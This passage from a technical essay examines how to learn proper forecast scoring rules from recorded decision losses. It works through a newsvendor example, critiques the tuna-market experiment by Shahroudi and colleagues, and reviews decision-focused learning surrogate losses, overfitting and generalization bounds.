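The last term depends only on demand, not on the quality of the forecast. Suppose she orders 55.6 units every month, and demand is 20 in one month and 90 in another. Her order is wrong by about 35 units both times, and her regrets are similar, at 427 and 517, but her raw losses are 127 and −833. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the term 15d has about five times the variance of her regret, so fitting the score to raw losses mostly means fitting variation in demand.

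A threshold-weighted CRPS cannot directly represent the demand term. When a forecast puts all its probability on the value that occurs, the score is always 0, whereas the raw loss is −15d. Fitting can still produce wrong weights that approximate the term.

Suppose her records contain only forecast B (55.6 with certainty), and the score has two bins that meet at 55.6. The lower bin's term is the number of units by which demand fell below 55.6, and the upper bin's term is the number by which it exceeded 55.6. Fitting the score to regret gives weights of 12 and 15 and a constant of 0. Her raw loss falls by 27 for every extra unit of demand up to 55.6, then stays at −833 because she has nothing left to sell, so fitting the score to raw losses gives weights of 27 and 0 and a constant of −833. Both fits match their targets exactly in every month.

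The two scores behave differently on new forecasts. The table shows how much worse than B two other single-value forecasts are.

| Forecast | Rise in expected regret | Rise in score fitted to regret | Rise in score fitted to raw loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.6 with certainty | 54 | 21 | 48 |
| 75.6 with certainty | 54 | 93 | 0 |

The score fitted to raw losses cannot detect overordering, so it would give the same result for a forecast of 100, which raises expected regret by 267. The score fitted to regret ranks B ahead of both alternatives, but it gets the sizes wrong because no threshold-weighted CRPS can reproduce her regret for every forecast. Training on a single forecast is an extreme case. With more varied forecasts, the distortion would be less clear-cut, but there would usually still be too much weight on low demand and too little on high demand.

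Dropping the term 15d does not change the ranking of the forecasters, because the term is the same for all of them. *The Data Driven Newsvendor* avoids the term by defining the manager's cost as the cost of units short plus the cost of units over. Raw loss is the right target only for predicting the profit itself.

To compute regret, the evaluator can get the loss of the best decision in hindsight from a cost formula or by rerunning the decision process with the outcome known. If the seller has only the totals in her accounts, she can add demand to the regression as a variable. Its coefficient can have either sign, and the score stays proper. With enough suitable data, the coefficient should be near −15, so the weights are fitted to the regret.

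The extra variable helps only if the forecasts change from month to month. If forecast B is issued every month, demand always equals 55.6 minus the lower bin's term plus the upper bin's term. The regression then fits equally well with weights of 12 and 15 and a demand coefficient of −15, or with weights of 27 and 0 and no demand term.

### Recovering a known weighting

Shahroudi and colleagues first tested their method on losses for which they knew the right answer. They generated data from two curves, a sine wave around a rising line and a parabola, and added noise. A small neural network learned to forecast a normal distribution for each case. They used 80% of the data to train this network, 10% to validate it and 10% to test it.

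The decision loss for each forecast in this test was its threshold-weighted CRPS, computed with a chosen chaining function rather than from a decision problem. The fitting procedure received the losses but not the chaining function.

They tried four such functions. One puts weight only on values above 0.5, another only on values between −0.5 and 1.5, and another has a weight that rises smoothly. The hardest is a sum of four sigmoids. Its weight has a narrow peak at −2 and a lower, broader one at 0.5. (The other two sigmoids hardly matter, since one is constant and the other is centred at −20, far below the data.)

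The network recovered the weighting almost exactly. The learned chaining function differed from the true one by a constant, which has no effect on the score, and the test errors were so close to zero that the paper does not list them. In a simpler check without probabilistic forecasts, the network found the exact way to stretch and compress x to turn the symmetric penalty 2x² into the asymmetric penalty ½(x⁴ + 2x³ + 2x²).

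These results are good evidence that the training works when the function family contains a right answer, but weak evidence about real decision losses. The losses came from the same family as the learned score, so an exact match was possible. They also contained no noise, because the forecast samples and the outcome determined them completely. The paper gives the proportions of the data split but not the total number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much data the recovery required.

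### The tuna test

The other experiment used a real decision problem with partly invented costs. Shahroudi and colleagues adapted a textbook exercise, *Stock optimization for seafood distribution center*, in which a distributor buys tuna each day before learning the demand. They made the purchases monthly and took demand and prices from a dataset on Tokyo's wholesale tuna market. Storage costs 7,000 euros for each unsold ton. Leftover fish does not carry over to the next month, so each month is a separate decision.

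The dataset covers 168 months. They reserved the last 24 for testing and backtested a forecasting model on the first 144, which gave them 120 cases for fitting the score. The model was exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent months more weight than older ones. They report results for two subsets of the data but do not explain how they chose them. Errors are in millions of euros.

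| | CRPS, training | CRPS, test | Learned score, training | Learned score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset 1, mean absolute error | 2.54 | 3.39 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Subset 1, tau | −0.09 | −0.22 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Subset 2, mean absolute error | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Subset 2, tau | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On both subsets, the learned score follows the test results of the decisions much more closely than the CRPS does. For the second subset, the paper reports a test tau of 0.79 and a test error of 0.22 for the learned score, but its averages over the two subsets imply about 0.75 and 0.27, so the two printed values are doubtful. The differences are too small to change the overall comparison.

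The paper and Komisarenko's thesis both describe the average improvement in tau on the test months as 58%. This is an absolute increase of 0.58, from about 0.15 to 0.73, rather than a relative gain, which would make little sense because tau can be zero or negative. Ignoring ties, the CRPS ordered about 57% of pairs correctly and the learned score about 86%.

The fall in absolute error is weak evidence for the learned score. The CRPS is in units of demand (tons in this paper) and the decision results are in euros, so the difference between them mostly reflects the size of the monthly results. Any score on the right scale would do much better, even one that predicted the average training result every month. A fairer baseline would be the CRPS with a fitted slope and constant, which the paper does not include.

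Tau is unaffected by units. Shahroudi and colleagues introduce it as a way to check whether a score ranks forecasting models correctly, but their experiment had only one forecasting model, and they computed tau across months. A high value therefore means that the learned score can distinguish months with good results from months with bad ones. Testing whether it can also rank forecasters would require several of them, with the learned score and the decision loss averaged over the test months for each, and a comparison of the two rankings.

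Ranking months can be much easier than ranking forecasters when the target is raw profit. Suppose again that the seller always uses forecast B and that demand is uniform between 0 and 100. Across months, the CRPS has a tau of 0.90 with her regret but only 0.41 with her raw loss. Now suppose the score is simply minus demand, which ignores the forecast and so gives every forecaster the same score. Its tau is only 0.11 with her regret but 0.80 with her raw loss.

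The tuna forecasts and prices change over time, so these figures do not estimate what happened in the experiment. But the gain in tau could partly reflect differences in demand between months, and the published results do not separate this effect from forecast quality. Tau is also uncertain because there are only 24 test months.

It is unclear whether the target is a profit or a loss. The main text defines it as a profit, but the algorithm in the appendix chooses decisions by minimising it, as if it were a loss. If the tuna targets were profits, agreement with the CRPS would give a negative tau. The −0.22 on the first subset would then mean slight agreement, and the 0.51 on the second would mean that the CRPS tended to be worse in more profitable months.

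In the thesis, Komisarenko describes the target differently again, as the expected profit under the forecast distribution. That quantity does not depend on the outcome, and it would favour forecasters who predict high demand. The description is probably a slip, because the paper's algorithm uses the profit at the demand that occurred, as the method requires. Komisarenko also calls the experiments a proof of concept and names their limited scale as a key constraint.

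The purchase cost printed in the appendix cannot be right either. It is 2.5 times the selling price, so the distributor would lose money on every ton sold. The best response to any forecast would be to order nothing. Every month would then tie at zero profit, and no score could have a tau of 0.70 with the profits. *Stock optimization for seafood distribution center* requires a selling price above the purchase cost. Dividing the selling price by 2.5 instead of multiplying it would meet this requirement, making the purchase cost 40% of the selling price, but this is only a guess at the intended formula.

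The cost affects how to interpret the learned weights because it determines which quantile the distributor orders. If the cost were 40% of a selling price of 14,000 euros a ton, the distributor would order the 0.4 quantile. Shahroudi and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check which cost they used.

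## What the chosen function family can and cannot represent

An evaluator who fits a score to recorded losses has to choose it from some function family, such as the threshold-weighted CRPS with K bins. If no member of the family matches the losses, extra records will not close the gap. Write m(F, y) for the average loss over all cases with forecast F and outcome y. The expected squared gap between the fitted score and the losses is then

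noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Noise is the variation in losses among cases that share the same forecast and outcome. Approximation error is the average squared gap between m and the best score in the family. Estimation error is the extra gap that results when limited records lead the fit to choose a different member of the family. Only estimation error shrinks with more records. A larger family never has a higher approximation error, but it usually needs more records.

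Shahroudi and colleagues' recovery tests had zero approximation error by design, because the losses came from the same function family as the score. The seller's regret does not come from that family.

### Why threshold weights cannot reproduce the seller's regret

Forecast B (55.6 with certainty) and the true distribution G (uniform between 0 and 100) share the one quantile that matters to the seller, so her regret is the same under both, whatever the demand. A score that reproduced her regret would therefore have to rate them equally for every outcome.

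No threshold-weighted CRPS with positive weights can give G and B equal scores for every outcome. Such a score is strictly proper, so G has a strictly lower expected score than B when demand follows G. If the two scores were equal for every outcome, their expected values would also be equal.

Allowing some weights to be zero doesn't help. Let D(y) be B's score minus G's score when the outcome is y. As the outcome moves past a threshold, only the squared gaps at that threshold change, and the result is

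D′(y) = 2w(y) (F_B(y) − G(y)).

If the two forecasts tie for every outcome, D is zero everywhere and so is its slope. The weight must then be zero wherever the two distribution functions differ. F_B is 0 below 55.6 and 1 from there on, while G rises steadily, so they differ at every demand between 0 and 100. B and G can therefore tie for every outcome only if the weight is zero across the whole range of possible demand. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome, such as the 15d that separates regret from raw loss, does not change this, because the term cancels in D.

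The resulting error can be large. Suppose the seller has unlimited records, half from forecast B and half from G. The best fit with two bins that meet at 55.6 has weights of 12.5 and 15.2 and a constant of 48. Its root-mean-square error is 92, almost half the standard deviation of regret (192).

| Forecast | Expected regret | Expected value of the fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 333 | 275 |
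| B (55.6 with certainty) | 333 | 391 |
| C (uniform, 20 to 120) | 387 | 328 |

The fitted score ranks C ahead of B, as the ordinary CRPS does, although C costs the seller 54 more per period. More bins could lower the error but, by the argument above, could not remove it.

Shahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect match is sometimes impossible. Their example starts from the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gives to the outcome, and targets the CRPS. For a uniform forecast between 0 and 1, the logarithmic score is 0 for every outcome y, while the CRPS is y² − y + ⅓. They infer that no maps v and h can turn one score into the other. Their conclusion is correct, but they overlook that v stretches the outcome range and so changes the density. The score therefore gains the term log v′(y), which can vary with y.

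Comparing two forecasts at one outcome avoids the problem. For example, one forecast can be uniform while the other has density 2 up to 0.4, density 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and density 0 above 0.6. Both have density 1 at an outcome of 0.5, so their logarithmic scores are equal there under any v and h, but their CRPS values are 0.083 and 0.158.

### Weighting quantile levels

The CRPS can also be an average over quantile levels. Write q for the forecast's quantile at level α. Then

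CRPS(F, y) = ∫ 2 (1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y) dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1. At each level, the integrand charges 2(1 − α) per unit if the quantile is above the outcome and 2α per unit if it is below. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) describes how Gneiting and Ranjan used the two forms of the CRPS in 2011 to define two weighted versions. One is the threshold-weighted CRPS. The other, the quantile-weighted CRPS, has a weight for each level α instead, and it is also proper for any non-negative weights.

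The seller's regret is 13.5 times the integrand at α = 0.556, because 13.5 × 2 × 0.444 = 12 and 13.5 × 2 × 0.556 = 15. It is therefore a quantile-weighted CRPS with all its weight at one level. An ordinary weight function can only approach this by concentrating its weight in an ever narrower band, but a grid of separate levels can represent it exactly.

Fitting works as it did for the K-bin score, except that the integrand at each grid level replaces the bin terms. A grid with steps of 0.05 does not include 0.556, but putting all the weight on 0.55 matches the seller's regret to within about 8 for both B and G, whereas the two-bin threshold score was typically off by 92.

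Quantile weighting has the opposite limitation. Suppose a user has no costs unless demand exceeds 80. Point forecasts of 20 and 40 are then equally good for her. A threshold-weighted score with no weight below 80 treats them alike, but a quantile-weighted score cannot, because it applies the same penalty per unit of error at low demand as at high demand.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes quantile weighting as generally less useful, because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. This makes sense for extreme weather, where the outcome determines the damage, but the seller needs the emphasis on parts of the forecast distribution. Allen and colleagues point out that a score could easily weight both outcomes and quantile levels. Such a score would cover both users but would have many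 more weights to estimate.

An evaluator who has recorded only totals may not know which family suits her. She can look for different forecasts that lead to the same decision and check whether the fitted score separates them. She can also train an ordinary regression network on the same records, without the constraint that keeps a score proper. If that network predicts losses in new cases much better than the proper score does, the proper family is probably too narrow.

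### Costs that move with the price

Sometimes the inputs limit what the function family can represent. The best quantile level for a newsvendor changes with her prices and costs, as Liu also shows in *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026).

Suppose the seller's price drops from 25 to 15 in half of the months. Her margin falls from 15 to 5 and her quantile level from 0.556 to 5/17, or 0.294. With a uniform forecast between 0 and 100, she orders 55.6 units in a high-price month and 29.4 in a low-price month. If demand is 20, her regrets are 427 and 113. A score that depends only on the forecast and the outcome must be the same in both months. The best single value is 270, which is off by 157 in each.

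In the decomposition above, this error counts as noise. Neither more records nor a richer set of weights reduces it, but adding the price as an input does. A small network could turn the price into non-negative weights on quantile levels. The score stays proper if the price is known before demand arrives, because the weights are then fixed in advance for each case. If the price responds to demand, the weights depend on the outcome, and the score may reward dishonest forecasts.

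Shahroudi and colleagues' tuna test has this limitation. Prices change from month to month, but their chaining function takes only a quantity of fish as input. This may explain some of the error that remained in the test months.

### Fitting a separate loss around each case

Most experiments on the choice of function family come from decision-focused learning, where researchers fit surrogate losses for training prediction models. These models usually predict single values rather than distributions, so the evidence is only indirect, but it shows what happens when a fitted loss has the wrong shape.

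Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, introduced locally optimised decision losses, or LODLs. A prediction here is a list of numbers, such as the values of fifty resources, and a solver uses the whole list to make one decision. A single formula for the decision loss over all predictions and all true values would be hard to find, so they fit a separate loss to each training case:

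1. Take the true values y and create many sample predictions by adding random noise to them.
2. Solve the decision problem for each sample and compute the loss of that decision under the true values. Subtract the loss with a perfect prediction, which leaves the regret.
3. Fit a simple function of the prediction errors to these regrets by least squares.
4. Repeat for every case, then train the prediction model on the sum of the fitted losses.

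The error e_l is the predicted value of the l-th number minus its true value. The simplest family is a weighted squared error, the sum of w_l e_l² with positive weights w_l, so errors in some numbers can matter more than errors in others. The quadratic family adds products of different errors, e_l e_k, with coefficients chosen so that the total is never negative. Each family also has a "directed" version with separate coefficients for over- and under-prediction. Shah and colleagues also fitted an unconstrained four-layer neural network for comparison.

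They measured decision quality on a scale where random predictions get 0 and perfect predictions get 1. A negative value is worse than random.

| Training loss | Linear task | Web advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Weighted squared error | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Directed weighted squared error | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
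| Directed quadratic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.96 | 0.81 | −0.11 |
| Hand-made surrogate or direct training | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

In the linear task, the model has to pick the best of 50 resources. Each has a feature x and a true utility of 10x³ − 6.5x, but the model can only fit a straight line. The best resources are near x = 1, where the utility is 3.5. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the line with the lowest squared error slopes slightly downwards, so the model picks a resource near x = −1, where the utility is −3.5. (The 2022 paper gives the range of x as 0 to 1, but the line would then slope upwards and pick well. A later paper by the same group gives −1 to 1, which fits the results.)

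Predictions along a steep upward line would lead to the correct choice. They would be too high for the best resource and too low for many others, but neither error changes the choice. A symmetric penalty still adds loss for both errors, whatever its weights. The directed version can make that loss small, and decision quality rises from −0.93 to 0.96.

In web advertising, the model predicts how likely each of ten users is to click on each of five websites, and the solver picks two sites. A site's value is roughly the sum of its click rates. If the model is too high by 1 for one user and too low by 1 for another, the sum is still right, but if it is too high by 1 for both, the sum is off by 2. Any weighted squared error penalizes both cases equally. A quadratic loss such as (e₁ + e₂)², where e₁ and e₂ are the errors for the two users, gives penalties of 0 and 4.

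On the same task, extra data helped little when the family had the wrong shape. When Shah and colleagues raised the number of sample predictions per case from 50 to 5,000, decision quality improved from 0.68 to 0.93 with the quadratic loss, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 with the weighted squared error. These figures don't measure the fit itself, but the pattern is what one would expect from approximation error.

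The most flexible family is not necessarily the best choice. The unconstrained network can represent more shapes than any other family, yet on the portfolio task, training on it gave decisions worse than random. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a lack of convexity. The constrained losses are all lowest at the true values, but a network can have low points elsewhere, and training may move the model's predictions to one of them.

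The directed quadratic, as the paper defines it, is not generally convex, although the paper describes all four constrained families as convex. When one error changes sign, the coefficients that link it to other errors switch, so the loss can jump, which a convex function that is finite everywhere cannot do. The loss is still lowest at the true values, which may matter more than convexity.

### A counterexample and its arithmetic

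A loss can be convex and lowest at the truth in every case and still lead to the wrong prediction on average. Shah, Wilder and colleagues (2023) tried to show this with a small example in *Leaving the Nest*. Someone has a resource to give to person A or person B, and it should go to whoever would benefit more. B's utility is always 0.55. A's is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and nothing known beforehand indicates which. A's average utility is 0.5, so B should get the resource.

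Now fit a weighted squared error to each case. When A's utility is 0, giving A the resource causes a regret of 0.55. When A's utility is 1, giving it to B causes a regret of 0.45. Call the fitted weights w₀ and w₁. The model has to make the same prediction for A in both cases, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the weighted average

E[w y] / E[w] = w₁ / (w₀ + w₁).

Shah and colleagues report weights of 0.385 and 0.582, which give a prediction of 0.602. This is above 0.55, so A gets the resource. But these weights do not follow from their set-up. They use 15 evenly spaced predictions within 1 of A's true utility, and in each case four of these lead to the wrong decision, with absolute errors of 4/7, 5/7, 6/7 and 1. The least-squares weight is the sum of each squared error times its regret, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the errors. This gives weights of 0.363 and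 0.297, which lead to a prediction of 0.45 and the correct choice of B. With noise spread continuously over the same range, the prediction is 0.47 and the choice is still correct.

A small change to the example rescues the claim. Let the case (1, 0.55) have a chance of 0.57. A's average utility is now 0.57, so A should get the resource. The fitted weights are the same as before, and the prediction is

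(0.57 × 0.297) / (0.57 × 0.297 + 0.43 × 0.363) = 0.52.

This is below 0.55, so B gets the resource, and more data would not correct the mistake. With the 15-point grid, the fitted loss leads to the wrong choice whenever the chance is between 0.55 and about 0.60. The average loss in decision quality is below 0.05, so the example proves that the method can fail, but not that it fails badly.

This happens because each weight belongs to a case whose outcome is already known, so the weight varies with the outcome, as in the improper score w(y) × S(F, y). The model then shifts its prediction towards the outcomes with large weights.

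### Weights that depend only on what is known beforehand

To fix this, Shah and colleagues train a network that takes the features available at prediction time and returns the weights. Two cases with the same features get the same weight, whatever their outcomes, so the weight cancels from E[w y] / E[w] and leaves the ordinary mean. In the modified example, the prediction becomes 0.57 and A gets the resource.

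Their theorem says that a weighted squared error of this kind is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and an unlimited model, the prediction that minimises the loss also minimises expected regret. The theorem applies only when the objective is linear in the unknown quantities. Liu explains that the expected cost of a decision then depends only on the mean of each unknown, so the decision-maker needs only the means. The newsvendor objective is not linear in demand. If the seller's price were 100, she would need the 0.88 quantile, which is 88 when demand is uniform between 0 and 100. A weighted squared error with feature-based weights would still lead to a prediction of 50, the mean.

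The theorem doesn't cover the directed families either, which were the ones that worked in the linear task. A squared error that weights over- and under-prediction differently is lowest at an expectile, which generally differs from the mean.

The assumption of an unlimited model also makes the guarantee less useful than it sounds. Under that assumption, ordinary squared error leads to the mean too, so a learned loss is unnecessary. A learned loss is useful when the model cannot fit the mean everywhere, and the theorem does not cover that case.

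The experiments fit this reading. In web advertising, with 32 sample predictions per case, feature-based weights raised the result of the directed quadratic loss from 0.75 to 0.93, matching its result with 2,048 samples and separately fitted losses. This is because a network that maps features to weights can pool information across cases. In the linear task, the result of the weighted squared error improved only from −0.95 to −0.77. Feature-based weights reduced the number of samples needed, but the symmetric penalty was still the wrong shape. Drawing the samples from real models instead of adding noise to the true values helped much more in that task.

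The same rule applies to the seller's price in a learned forecast score. The weights may depend on anything known when the forecast is made, but not on information available only after the outcome.

### A network that is convex in the prediction

Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning*, sought a compromise between a fixed formula and an unconstrained network. They train one network for all cases, with the prediction and the true values as inputs. The part that carries the prediction from one hidden layer to the next has only non-negative weights and uses a convex, non-decreasing activation, while the part that carries the true values is unrestricted. The output is therefore a convex function of the prediction for any fixed true values. For each case, they also add a training example that assigns zero regret to a perfect prediction,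 to move the function's minimum towards the true values.

"Learning a forecast scoring rule from decision outcomes with a neural network" argues that such a network can represent any ordinary network with the same number of layers, and can therefore model the decision loss accurately. This can be true of how the loss varies with the true values, but not of how it varies with the prediction. In the example above, when A's utility is 0, regret is zero for any prediction below 0.55 and 0.55 for any prediction above it. The network is convex in the prediction, so once its output starts to rise, it has to keep rising and cannot level off like this.

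Liu lists a related property of linear decision problems. Doubling every predicted cost changes neither the decision nor the regret. A loss with its only minimum at the truth nevertheless penalises a prediction of twice the true costs. This misfit is partly deliberate in training, because an exact copy of the regret would be flat almost everywhere and give the model no direction in which to improve. An evaluator doesn't need that direction, so the misfit is an error when the loss is used to evaluate forecasts.

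Jeon and colleagues measured regret as a share of worst-case regret, so lower is better. They used 32 samples per case. LANCER, one of the methods they compared, also learns its loss with a neural network, but alternates between updating the loss and updating the prediction model.

| Training method | Inventory | Advertising (hardest version) | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.189 |
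| LODL, directed quadratic | 0.378 | 0.503 | 0.193 |
| Feature-based weighted squared error | 0.371 | 0.510 | 0.187 |
| Feature-based directed quadratic | 0.369 | 0.492 | 0.256 |
| LANCER | 0.182 | 0.490 | 0.246 |
| Partly convex network | 0.174 | 0.468 | 0.185 |

Of these tests, the inventory problem is the most similar to the seller's problem. The model predicts a probability for each of five demand levels (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20), and the company then chooses how much to order. All three squared-error losses led to worse decisions than ordinary training, while both network losses led to better ones. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' greater expressiveness.

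This is plausible for the weighted squared error, which compares probabilities level by level and ignores how far apart the levels are. If the levels have equal weights and demand is 20, it penalises a confident forecast of 10 as much as a confident forecast of 1. The directed quadratic has cross terms that could capture some of this, so its poor result may be due more to the small number of samples.

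The partly convex network did not always have the lowest regret. In the easiest version of the advertising problem, with 16 samples per case, its regret was 0.090, compared with 0.064 for direct training through the decision problem. In a harder version, its regret was 0.272, compared with 0.242 for ordinary training. Jeon and colleagues also list the need to choose samples carefully as a remaining limitation.

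When the predictions are probabilities, as in the inventory problem, the network is in effect a scoring rule, but its design does not guarantee that it is proper. Like the network, the absolute-gap penalty from the rain example is convex and lowest when the forecast is certain and correct, yet it is improper. An evaluator who used such a network to compare forecasters could therefore reward them for reporting probabilities they do not believe.

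### Work since 2025

Shahroudi and colleagues' 2025 method guarantees propriety, which these earlier losses did not, but it lacks most of their flexibility. The published tests of the method do not include a quantile-weighted alternative.

Most research on surrogate losses has focused on designing losses that are easier to optimise than the decision loss itself, rather than on learning losses from decision results. Liu's tutorial names several newer designs, including LAVA, WISE and PEAR. Its main examples of losses learned from decision results are still the two methods by Shah and colleagues and an earlier one that learns a smaller version of the optimisation problem. Statistical guarantees cover far fewer problems than the methods can handle, and much of the theory concerns linear objectives with known constraints.

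The seller needs only one quantile of demand, but Er and Liu found problems with several products in which no single predicted value for each unknown leads to the best decision. Even a perfectly fitted loss for point predictions would fail in those cases, because the decision-maker needs the joint distribution of demand.

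## Overfitting when recorded decisions are few

A score with many adjustable weights can fit its training cases too closely. Recorded losses contain noise from events that the score does not take as inputs, such as a broken freezer. Least squares does not separate this noise from other variation in the losses, so a flexible score partly fits the noise. It then matches new cases poorly despite matching the records well, even when both come from the same source. The score is still proper, but noisy weights can make it rank imperfect forecasts in the wrong order.

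### What each extra weight costs

For the K-bin score, we can calculate this cost. Suppose each recorded loss is the correct weighted sum of the bin terms plus noise with variance σ², and the evaluator estimates the K weights from n cases by ordinary least squares. Write A for the table of bin terms, with one row per case, and ε for the list of noise values. The error in the fitted weights is then

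ŵ − w = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀε.

Each fitted weight is therefore the true weight plus a mixture of the accidents in the records. On a new case, these errors add to the squared gap between score and loss. If the bin terms are Gaussian with mean zero, the average addition is

σ² × K / (n − K − 1).

With 120 cases, as in the tuna test, 5 weights add about 4% of the noise variance (5/114), and 60 weights add about 102% (60/59). The training gap shrinks as weights are added, because its expected value is σ²(1 − K/n), where σ² is the noise variance, K is the number of weights and n is the number of cases.

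| Weights | Squared gap on training cases (σ² = 1) | Squared gap on new cases (σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.26 |

An evaluator who looked only at the training column would choose 100 weights. To reduce the overfitting with 60 weights to the level with 5, she would need about 1,430 monthly cases, or 119 years of records.

The formula also assumes that the noise is independent and has the same variance across cases. It leaves out the constant term, and including it raises the two figures to about 5% and 105%. Correlation between bins does not affect the result, but real bin terms are skewed and never negative. A bin at the top of the range may have a sizeable term in only a handful of months, and those months then determine its weight almost entirely. Narrow bins can therefore do much more harm than the formula suggests.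 Approximation error adds to the harm because the part of the loss that the family cannot represent acts much like extra noise.

Overfitting distorts the individual weights more than the predictions. Suppose the seller receives forecast B (55.6 with certainty) every month, demand is uniform between 0 and 100, and her regret contains noise with a standard deviation of 50. With 120 months of data, the standard error of a typical weight is about 1 when the bins are 20 units wide, but more than 40 when there are 60 bins. The true weights are only 12 and 15. A narrow bin contains fewer months, and the loss changes less across it, so the noise easily hides the slope.

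### Non-negative and smooth weights

The constraint that keeps the score proper also reduces overfitting. If the bin terms are uncorrelated and the true weights are all zero, half of the unconstrained estimates would be negative. The constraint sets these to zero, which halves the extra error. It reduces the error almost not at all for a weight that is many standard errors above zero.

Non-negative weights can help more when the bins are narrow. If the seller always has forecast B, they prevent the score from falling as demand moves further from 55.6 in either direction, so the score cannot follow every rise and fall in the recorded losses. Fitting a non-decreasing curve to 120 cases of pure noise gives an idea of the size of the effect. At the recorded points, the fit adds an expected squared error of σ² × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/120)/120, about 4.5% of the noise variance, however many steps the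 curve may have. Five unconstrained weights would add about as much. The error is larger if the true curve rises, because the fitted curve can then follow some of the noise without falling.

Smoothness reduces overfitting by tying neighbouring weights together. If the evaluator divides 60 bins into groups of 12 and gives every bin in a group the same weight, she has only 5 weights to estimate, and the loss from overfitting returns to 4%. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights ties them together less strictly, and the formula then applies roughly, with K replaced by a smaller "effective" number of weights. Both methods introduce approximation error if the real costs jump at some threshold, for example where the seller's cold store is full.

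### The tuna network

Shahroudi and colleagues' network for the tuna test had 50 units in the input map and two layers of 10 units in the output map. If every unit has a bias and each map ends in a linear layer, the input map has 151 parameters and the output map has 141. The total is 292, which is more than two parameters for each of the 120 months. Using a straight line as the output map would reduce the total to 153.

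Neither number can replace K in the formula, which fails when there are as many weights as cases. Many of the parameters are also redundant. For example, a unit whose kinks lie outside the range of the data contributes only a straight line within that range.

The monotone constraint stops the chaining function from falling but doesn't limit how steeply the function can rise. The function can still jump between two neighbouring demand values, which puts a very large weight on the narrow range between them.

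Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters, discourages such jumps because they require large parameters, but the paper's setting of 0.00001 is weak. If all 292 parameters were about 1 and the losses were in millions of euros, the penalty would be about 0.003, whereas the average squared training gap on the first subset was at least 0.5. Weight decay also pulls the network towards zero, where every forecast gets the same score, rather than towards the ordinary CRPS.

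Training ran for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), ten times as many as in the synthetic experiments, which gave the network more opportunity to fit noise. Shahroudi and colleagues list early stopping as optional and do not say whether they used it here.

The published errors show little overfitting. On the first subset, the learned score's mean absolute error was 40% higher in the test months than in training. The CRPS has no fitted parameters, but its error was also 33% higher in the test months, so those months were probably harder for any score. On the second subset, the learned score's error hardly changed. With sixty unconstrained weights, the error would have roughly doubled from training to testing. The network therefore seems to have been much less flexible in practice than its parameter count suggests, though two test periods of 24 months are limited evidence.

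### How far 24 test months can be trusted

The rank agreement in the tuna test is itself an estimate. If a score and the losses are unrelated and the n cases are independent, Kendall's tau has a standard error of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ),

which is about 0.15 for 24 cases. A useless score would therefore have a tau outside the range from −0.29 to 0.29 about one time in twenty. The CRPS's test value of −0.22 on the first subset is compatible with no association at all. The learned score's values, 0.70 and 0.79, are far outside the range.

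On the second subset, the CRPS already had a tau of 0.51, so the improvement was only 0.28. Standard errors are smaller when the association is strong, and for roughly normal data they would be about 0.11 for the CRPS and 0.06 for the learned score. If the two errors were independent, the improvement would be only a little over two standard errors. This is encouraging but not conclusive, and most of the evidence comes from the first subset.

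These calculations treat the months as independent, which monthly tuna prices and demand are not. When high-loss months cluster together and high scores do too, a few long spells can produce a strong correlation by chance. Suppose each series has a correlation of 0.6 between one month and the next, and that it fades at the same rate over longer gaps. By a standard approximation, 24 months are then worth about

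24 × (1 − 0.36)/(1 + 0.36) ≈ 11

independent ones, and the standard error of tau rises to about 0.23. If only one of the two series is persistent, this effect disappears.

### What the theory guarantees

Shahroudi and colleagues give no bound on how many cases their fit requires. The closest theory, on decision-focused learning, instead addresses how well a trained prediction model will perform in later decisions.

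*Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) studies problems in which a model predicts a list of costs and a solver then chooses the decision with the lowest total cost. It bounds the gap between a model's average regret on the training cases and its expected regret on new ones. The bounds assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the total cost is linear in the unknown costs, and the set of allowed decisions is known, bounded and convex. They hold for every model in the chosen class at once, so they apply however the model was trained.

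If the allowed decisions form a polyhedron with N corners, and a linear model predicts d costs from p features, the main term of the bound is

2ω √( 2dp ln(nN²) / n ),

where ω is the largest possible regret. A second, smaller term depends on the confidence level. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The number of corners appears only inside the logarithm, which is important because it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

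Bounds of this type are usually far too loose to use as estimates. For example, suppose a buyer predicts the prices of five suppliers from two features and picks the cheapest. With 120 cases, the main term is 2.3ω, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. Reducing the main term to a tenth of ω would take about 120,000 cases. For decision sets with a strongly curved boundary, El Balghiti and colleagues prove other bounds that do not depend explicitly on the number of features or costs.

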